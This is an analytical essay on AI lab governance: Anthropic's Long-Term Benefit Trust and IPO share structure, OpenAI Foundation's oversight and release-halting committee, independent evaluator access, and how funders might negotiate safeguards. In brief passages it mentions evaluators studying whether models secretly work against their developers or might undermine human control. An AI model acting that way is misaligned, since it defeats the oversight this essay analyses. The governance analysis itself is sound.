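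The investors also no longer have their own board seat. As first-round investors, Tallinn and Moskovitz could probably vote for the preferred stockholders' director. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, all shareholders vote together on the three seats that the Trust does not fill, and the founders hold a majority of the votes.

FTX's much larger investment bought no votes, although its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was giving heavily to work on AI risk at the time. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold its stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic to institutional buyers in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a reported price of $884 million, though this may cover only part of the stake. If the shares had carried votes, the estate would have sold those too, presumably to whoever paid most. A funder whose influence depends on its shares can therefore lose that influence through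 its own misfortunes, even if the company keeps its promises.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities. A charity may be content with this as long as it trusts him, but it can hardly use those votes to restrain him.

### Four seats out of seven

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect directors but no claim on profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of seats the Trust could fill grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. The Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. It can also remove them.

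The listing added one Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by seven of the founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, and the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. It lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

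The founders' voting power barely depends on their wealth. Lichtenberg reports that they each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could give that much away and still control the general vote. But that vote can't fill the Trust's four seats, so the founders need the trustees' cooperation to control the board.

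The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. According to a chart in Zinner's article, one of the four needs an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval refused, the Trust could fill only three seats, which is not a majority.

The Trust also seems to have had four directors in place for only a few weeks. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, and Jay Kreps, an earlier appointee, resigned in May. That left Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. loops found the fourth seat still empty on 7 October. With three directors on each side, the board could tie, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could usually break the tie. So for more than four months, while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei could usually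 have decided votes that divided the Trust's directors from the rest. The trustees could have prevented this by appointing a fourth director.

### The trustees

The trustees choose one another by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, with no term limit. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of GiveWell. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

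Of the five trustees Anthropic announced in 2023, only Shah remains. Losing four of five in about three years is an annual loss rate of roughly 50%. That rate would be disastrous for a funder with a single nominee, but it does less harm to a body that picks its own new members.

The latest departure is more troubling than the number. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The rules bar trustees from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but they did not stop him from taking a senior job there. There is no sign that he went easy on the company beforehand, but a trustee who might want such a job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it.

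The trustees may also lack the knowledge to object at the right moment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The same could be said of the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both have managed large organisations, but neither is known for technical work on AI, so they will have to rely heavily on what Anthropic's managers tell them, as OpenAI's directors did before 2023.

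Between appointments, the trustees mostly advise. Anthropic stated in its filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). The earlier charter entitled them to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give them time to act through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, however, reports that the Trust can block important decisions.

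It is unclear whether those decisions include the release of a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on such a question (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A board that can dismiss the chief executive can presumably insist, but it would have to threaten something as drastic as dismissal to win an ordinary argument.

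### Who can overrule the Trust?

Anthropic's stockholders have long been able to change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, under what the company described as "failsafe" provisions. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The same critic later got the company's charter from the State of Delaware and reported the voting thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. The thresholds did not remove the critic's concerns, though finding nothing worse in the charter was mildly reassuring.

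Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026, and loops found no clause in the new version that let other shareholders override the Trust. To convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares, they would have needed the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that could restrict whom the Trust appoints. Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

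The prospectus also disclosed how trustees choose their successors and introduced a new group of voters, employees other than the founders. They receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the plan as giving employees a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

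If he is right, the listing has changed who threatens the Trust. As recently as June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. Amazon and Google now hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares generally have no vote, and ordinary shareholders can't win a general vote against the founders if the founders are united. The Trust is therefore fairly well protected from investors who want faster profits, but much less protected from the people who run Anthropic and work there.

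OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023, so they had to threaten to resign to get Altman back. At Anthropic, the founders and employees might be able to remove a troublesome Trust without anyone leaving.

This would matter less if the founders were more cautious than the trustees, which is quite possible. The founders left OpenAI partly over safety, while most of the trustees made their careers in other fields. A safety funder might then be glad that the founders have the final say. But the funder would be relying on the judgement of seven people, any four of whom can decide how to vote their share, and the Trust would add little.

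Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* carries a Reuters report that, once the founders' special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so in principle the Trust becomes more powerful as the founders leave. For a funder who cares about the 2030s, this is one of the better features of the design.

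### What a delay would cost

Suppliers have leverage over Anthropic that the trustees can't remove by a vote. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about $5.9 billion a month, compared with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Bills of that size give Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing products that sell.

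Google's position is particularly strong. It can tie funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo reports, and $10 billion of the financing it had committed was still to come after the listing. Google has thus made funding conditional, as a safety funder would like to do, but the condition is growth. There is no evidence that Google or any other supplier has used such rights to press Anthropic to take risks.

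On the other hand, Anthropic could delay a model for some months without running out of money. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these would cover the next year's commitments three and a half times over, even if Anthropic had no revenue. Its directors therefore have less excuse for giving in to pressure than OpenAI's board had in 2023, when employees and investors were waiting for a particular share sale.

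### The promise to pause

The best public test of Anthropic's restraint is the promise it made to itself in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more powerful models. According to a passage quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models got ahead of the safeguards. One critic recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses had himself bound before he heard the sirens.

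Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, about two years and five months after making them. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the commitments and at $965 billion by May 2026.

Anthropic holds that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own initiative but will do nothing further unless its rivals do the same. This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic stopped and its competitors carried on, the world might get equally dangerous models from companies that took less care. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so the argument doesn't explain why it changed its mind when it did. The cost of a pause had risen enormously in the meantime, and Anthropic may also have lost hope that others would follow its example.

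On 18 November 2026, two days before the share sale closed, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

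The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic, and their number is weak evidence about what it should do. Their main accusation is easier to check, and Mowshowitz found support for it in the prospectus. He describes self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. This doesn't seem to have troubled investors. Anthropic sold more than 1.1 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

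Anthropic nevertheless still does some of what it no longer promises. Its recent training delay, its restraint over Claude Mythos and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms probably cost it money, and they count in favour of its leaders. But no public evidence suggests that the Trust or any funder caused them. Funders have had some of the careful behaviour they hoped for, but any who relied on the written commitment would have nothing left to enforce.

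### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders gave the nonprofit control over the company in 2019, but two state governments largely shaped the form that control takes today. After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI set out to restructure so it could raise money more easily. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little meaningful control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the nonprofit's charitable purpose, reviewed the plans for about a year.

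The version they accepted in October 2025 turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a 26% stake. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it also kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns.

The memorandum also explicitly gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is much more specific than any power Anthropic's trustees are known to have. It is also far easier to use than the right to dismiss a chief executive, because a delayed model gives staff no obvious reason to walk out.

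The committee still has to decide to step in. In OpenAI's normal procedure, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee does nothing, perhaps because it was told too little or too late, the release goes ahead. There is no publicly known case of the committee overruling the company to stop a launch.

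Many of the Foundation directors who would have to overrule the company also sit on its board, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake, since a 26% holding would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's 2026 funding round. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $11 billion that it could have given away. Aprill said of its directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is partly insulated from these pressures because he serves only on the Foundation's board.

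### What Paul Christiano can and cannot do

In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, its second director who does not sit on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and then worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. He had also been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He is the kind of person a safety funder would have liked to nominate, but no funder is known to have had the right to appoint him.

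He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This limits him less than it might appear to, because he is a full member of the Foundation's board, which chooses the company's directors, and of the safety committee, which can halt a release. He can hear what the company's directors are planning in time to use his votes on those two bodies. His technical knowledge also makes the committee more likely to recognise a bad decision.

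He is still only one member of the committee and has to persuade the others, as Karnofsky did. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed that he also remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. OpenAI has gained a well-qualified critic, but the government can no longer use him for evaluations, one of the things he did best. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how much the committee listens to him.

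### Did OpenAI's legal rights last after all?

In November 2023 the authority of OpenAI's nonprofit seemed to mean very little. Three years later the nonprofit still controls the company, even after a restructuring that might have ended its control. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that the investors would soon get rid of it has been wrong so far.

The directors' decision to dismiss Altman failed because they needed employees, Microsoft and investors to accept it, and had only a few days to win them over. The right to choose directors survived because the attorneys general didn't need anyone at OpenAI to agree with them. They had no shares in the company, didn't depend on its computers, and could take a year over their review. OpenAI couldn't complete its restructuring smoothly while they objected, so it had a reason to bargain.

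This should make a funder more optimistic about keeping a legal right than about winning a dispute by using it. In the earlier calculation, it supports a higher *h* but hardly affects *w*. Even the evidence about *h* is weak. The nonprofit has controlled the company for about seven and a half years without losing that right, but a right with an annual loss rate of 40% would have a 5% chance of lasting that long, since exp(−0.4 × 7.5) ≈ 0.05.

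Most of the directors who used the right in 2023 lost their seats, though the right itself survived. If a funder had nominated one of those who lost their seats, that funder would have gained very little from the survival of nonprofit control.

The terms may change again. One critic told Fortune in June that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, and a future one may care less about AI or need OpenAI's goodwill. Still, OpenAI would have to ask an outsider, probably in public, while Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to change the Trust's powers without asking anyone outside the company.

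| Arrangement | Where it came from | How it has weakened or could weaken | Known use against the company's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors' votes at Anthropic | Funders bought them | The founders' 50.1% already outweighs them | None |
| Muehlhauser's place on Anthropic's board | Tallinn, an investor, argued for it | He left in 2024 with no successor from Open Philanthropy | None |
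| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's founders designed it | Founders and employees together may be able to overrule it | None |
| OpenAI Foundation's power over directors | The founders designed it, and two states insisted on keeping it | OpenAI could ask the states to relax the terms | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, then took him back |
| OpenAI's power to halt releases through its safety committee | Set out in the agreement with California | The committee may not know enough, or may not want to act | None |

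### How much smaller should the discount be?

The safeguards at both companies deserve better odds than a typical funder's seat. Suppose somebody wants to stop a dangerous but lucrative release in the next five years. The Trust already has its seats, so *g* is 1. If there is an 80% chance that it still has them then, a 20% chance that its directors win the dispute, and a 50% chance that they use the win well, the combined chance is 8%. OpenAI's committee has an explicit power to halt releases, which might raise its chance of winning to 30%. But OpenAI may ask for easier terms, so the committee's chance of keeping that power might be only 75%. With the same 50% chance of using the win well, the combined chance is about 11%.

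These are all guesses, but they imply a discount of around 90%, lower than the 95–99% proposed earlier for a funder that wants to halt a profitable product. A single public case of either body stopping a launch that management wanted would justify a much smaller discount.

These better odds don't apply to a new funder's money. Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, so a sum the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would have made almost no difference, and the shares it bought couldn't have outvoted the founders. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director, so investors can't elect any. A funder that bought shares in either company today would get almost no formal say and should expect less influence than Open Philanthropy could in 2017.

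The safeguards also slightly reduce the value of any influence a funder gets. The earlier example assumed a 50% chance that the company would make the wrong decision without the funder, which made changing the decision worth $1 billion. If the Trust would correct 8% of those mistakes anyway, the chance falls to 46% and the value to $920 million. A funder that finds the Trust reassuring therefore has slightly less reason to pay for its own seat.

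## What terms could a funder ask for before paying?

A small funder has almost no bargaining power over Anthropic or OpenAI today. But a younger company that still needs the money might agree to terms that neither Open Philanthropy nor DeepMind's founders obtained.

In a discussion soon after OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, thought the company's safety-minded backers should have asked why Altman was giving them power. Perhaps he didn't trust his future self and wanted somebody to restrain him. In that case, they could have got him to explain publicly why he wanted safeguards, so that outsiders would sympathise with the board in a later fight. Or perhaps sharing power with people who worried about AI raised his status at the time but would later stop doing so. Dai's remedy for that was to keep safety prestigious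 through speeches and articles by the backers and Altman himself. A funder that suspects a founder is sharing power for status has more reason to want its rights in writing.

### Holding back money

A funder that pays in stages keeps some bargaining power until the last payment. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in three yearly instalments. The last, of $10 million, was probably due around the time OpenAI was setting up its for-profit company in 2019, after Musk had left and before Microsoft had invested. Open Philanthropy could have made that instalment conditional on a permanent right to choose a director.

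Instalments give a funder leverage only if losing the unpaid money would matter to the company, so stretching the same grant over a longer period would have achieved little. Ten yearly payments of $3 million, starting in March 2017, would have left $9 million unpaid in November 2023, when Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

Both sides must also be able to tell whether the company has met the condition. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a payment depended on "responsible development", the two sides could argue about it every year, and the funder would be tempted to give way because withholding the money might end the relationship. They could much more easily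 check whether the company had published its test results before a launch, although it could do that without becoming any safer.

DeepMind's founders were selling, so they would have needed to hand over the company in stages. They might have kept a few shares that carried a veto until Google had a working Ethics Board. Google could have offered a lower price or refused. Alphabet later used a similar method on the founders when it delayed the date they could leave with their full payment.

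### A seat or a veto

A lasting right to appoint a director lets a funder replace its representative when that person leaves. If the right doesn't depend on owning shares, the funder also keeps it when larger investors arrive. Such a right would have let Open Philanthropy replace Karnofsky in 2021 with somebody unconnected to Anthropic. It would have had to be in the nonprofit's bylaws, in a clause that nobody could change without the funder's consent, since the other directors could otherwise have deleted it. Even then, the funder's director would have had only one vote, and the other directors could have enlarged the board or given the important work to a committee that excluded the funder's director.

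A veto lets a funder block a decision without winning a vote. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have asked for a veto over creating a for-profit company or weakening the nonprofit's control. It might not have wanted to block the for-profit company, because OpenAI needed the money, but it could have consented in exchange for better safeguards. For example, any large investor could have been required to promise not to hire OpenAI's staff as a group, if competition law allowed it. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was a large part of why the board gave in.

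At DeepMind, a veto over mergers with other parts of Google might have prevented or delayed the 2023 merger with Google Brain. But Google could have got much the same result by moving one team at a time. The founders would then have had to argue about what counted as a merger, as they might have had to about what counted as AGI.

Later investors may also refuse to invest until the funder gives up its veto. The funder would then have to either give up its main protection or tell several hundred employees that it had blocked the deal that would fund their work. OpenAI's directors faced anger from employees in 2023 and gave in after five days.

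### Information and the freedom to criticise

OpenAI's board would have known about ChatGPT in advance if the company had owed it 30 days' notice of every launch, though the directors might well have approved the launch anyway. If they had also had a right to talk to staff without managers present, they might have heard complaints like Murati's earlier, and from more than one person. With a month's notice instead of three days, DeepMind's partner hospitals could have objected together to Google's takeover of the health unit. A company can weaken such rights by sending too much material or by reading the clauses narrowly.

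A public right to criticise makes it harder for a company to capture a funder. Dai suggested that OpenAI's backers could have refused to support Altman, which would have left them free to criticise OpenAI from outside and push for regulation. Or they could have made their support explicitly and publicly conditional on being free to criticise OpenAI and try to constrain it, even if they joined its board. Dai thought they should then have reminded the public of this often, partly by using that freedom. Dai wanted past and present employees to have the same freedom, so that outsiders would have learned why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

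The condition needs to be public because executives can more easily treat unexpected criticism as disloyalty. Toner's 2023 paper led to a dispute about whether she should stay on the board. If Altman had publicly accepted such criticism in 2017, his complaint would have been much weaker. Employees who had heard directors criticise the company for years might also have been less shocked by his dismissal.

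Even with this freedom to speak, directors must keep confidences, and people may still lack the courage to criticize the company. The company can also punish a critic without breaking any promise, for example by answering their emails more slowly.

### Lawyers and enforcement

A funder could also pay for lawyers who answer only to the independent directors. Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, such lawyers might have advised the board to interview the people named in Sutskever's memo and to prepare a fuller explanation for the staff. Dai recommended hiring experts in corporate politics. They might have helped more than lawyers, because the directors had the legal right to act and still lost. A cautious lawyer might even have advised the directors to stay silent, as they did, and their silence hurt them.

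DeepMind's founders had good lawyers, but they also needed someone outside both companies with the right to sue Google and the money to do it. The wording of that right matters a lot. For example, a judge ruled that Ben & Jerry's directors could not sue on the company's behalf.

A funder could ask for an arbitrator who must rule within ten days, and for any disputed launch to wait for the ruling. The deadline matters because a funder disputing a launch may have only a week to act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce OpenAI's obligations without its consent, but they reviewed its restructuring for about a year. A company racing its competitors would probably resist this arbitration clause more than any other, since even a short automatic delay could set it back a lot.

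### Access without an investment

Outside evaluators have recently obtained some of these rights without buying shares or taking a board seat. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, which would rule out an investor such as Tallinn.

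Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, but it also decides what belongs in them. These terms are still better than the older ones, which allowed Anthropic to veto the entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), though it made no redactions.

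The new terms were soon tested when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The right to publish therefore held at an awkward time for Anthropic, about two weeks before its share sale closed, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

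OpenAI's terms are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four groups OpenAI chose can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

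The four agreements differ. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns.

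The fourth group, the nonprofit Transluce, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and accepts no payment beyond its computing costs. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and any extra access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. A director appointed by a funder may also have a vote, but too little information to go with it.

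A funder negotiating access to information should ask for the right to explain the conditions of that access publicly, because this may be its only remedy if the company interprets the deal narrowly. Apollo secured such a right in its deal with OpenAI, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes it as an essential part of the deal. By early December, the two were arguing about access. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that other researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

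Critics doubt that any such arrangement can restrain a company. A month before the new terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that the two organizations' staff had close social ties. The first objection still seems right, since neither company has to renew its arrangement. METR's November findings are modest evidence against the second.

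A safety funder that supports an evaluator instead of buying a board seat doesn't endorse the company or help pay for its models, and no later investor can dilute the evaluator's access. But an evaluator has no vote and must persuade somebody who does. The funder should also count only the extra work its donation pays for, because METR and Transluce negotiated their own access.

### What a refusal reveals

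The main difficulty with strict terms is that companies with other sources of money can refuse them, while the companies that accept may need the terms least. Suppose half of all companies are sincere about sharing power, and that among companies that need money, 60% of the sincere ones and 20% of the insincere ones accept strict terms. A refusal then lowers the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to 33%. Among companies with plenty of other investors, the acceptance rates might be 15% and 5%, and a refusal would lower the chance only to 47%.

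A rich company's refusal is therefore very weak evidence about its sincerity, but it does show that the company can do without the funder's money. For that reason alone, the funder should lower its estimated chance of winning a later dispute. The funder can learn more about sincerity by asking for something the company could easily grant. A company can have many respectable reasons to refuse a veto over product launches, including other investors' objections, but few for refusing to let a donor criticise it in public.

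A company that accepts the terms is more likely to be sincere, but the terms then have less expected value because they improve decisions less at sincere companies. Suppose the terms would raise the chance of a right decision by 5 percentage points at a sincere company and 25 points at an insincere one. If every company signed, the average improvement would be 15 points. With the acceptance rates above, three-quarters of the companies that sign are sincere, and the average falls to 10 points.

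The terms may be worth more than this suggests, because a sincere company can change. If Altman wanted protection against his future self, as Dai thought possible, he was a sincere founder who badly needed strict terms.

### Choosing between two offers

Suppose a funder wants a company to delay a launch that is about five years away. The funder can take a board seat with no other terms, or ask for staged payments and a lasting right to appoint a director. Changing the decision is worth $1 billion, and either deal costs $60 million, including the endorsement and the harm from speeding up AI. The probabilities are guesses, multiplied as before. Annual loss rates again compound continuously, so at a rate of 14%, the funder's chance of still holding the seat after five years is exp(−0.14 × 5), or about 50%.

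| | Bare seat | Staged payments and lasting right |
|---|---|---|
| Company grants the right | 95% | 100% |
| Funder still holds it after five years | 50% (14% annual loss rate) | 78% (5% annual loss rate) |
| Funder wins the dispute | 20% | 25% |
| Funder uses the win well | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the influence works | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| Expected gain | −$3 million | $57 million |

The first figure for the stricter deal is 100% because the funder pays nothing until the company has signed. Most of the improvement comes from keeping the board seat, since the funder's director still has only one vote.

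The company may refuse. If there is a 40% chance that it signs, and the funder spends $2 million on lawyers either way, asking for the stricter deal is worth about $21 million on average. But if the companies that sign would make the wrong decision half as often as others, changing the decision is worth $500 million. In that case, a signed deal loses about $1.5 million even before the lawyers' fees.

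If the company refuses, the funder shouldn't accept the seat alone, because that deal loses money on these figures. A company that expects the funder to accept it also has no reason to agree to stricter terms.
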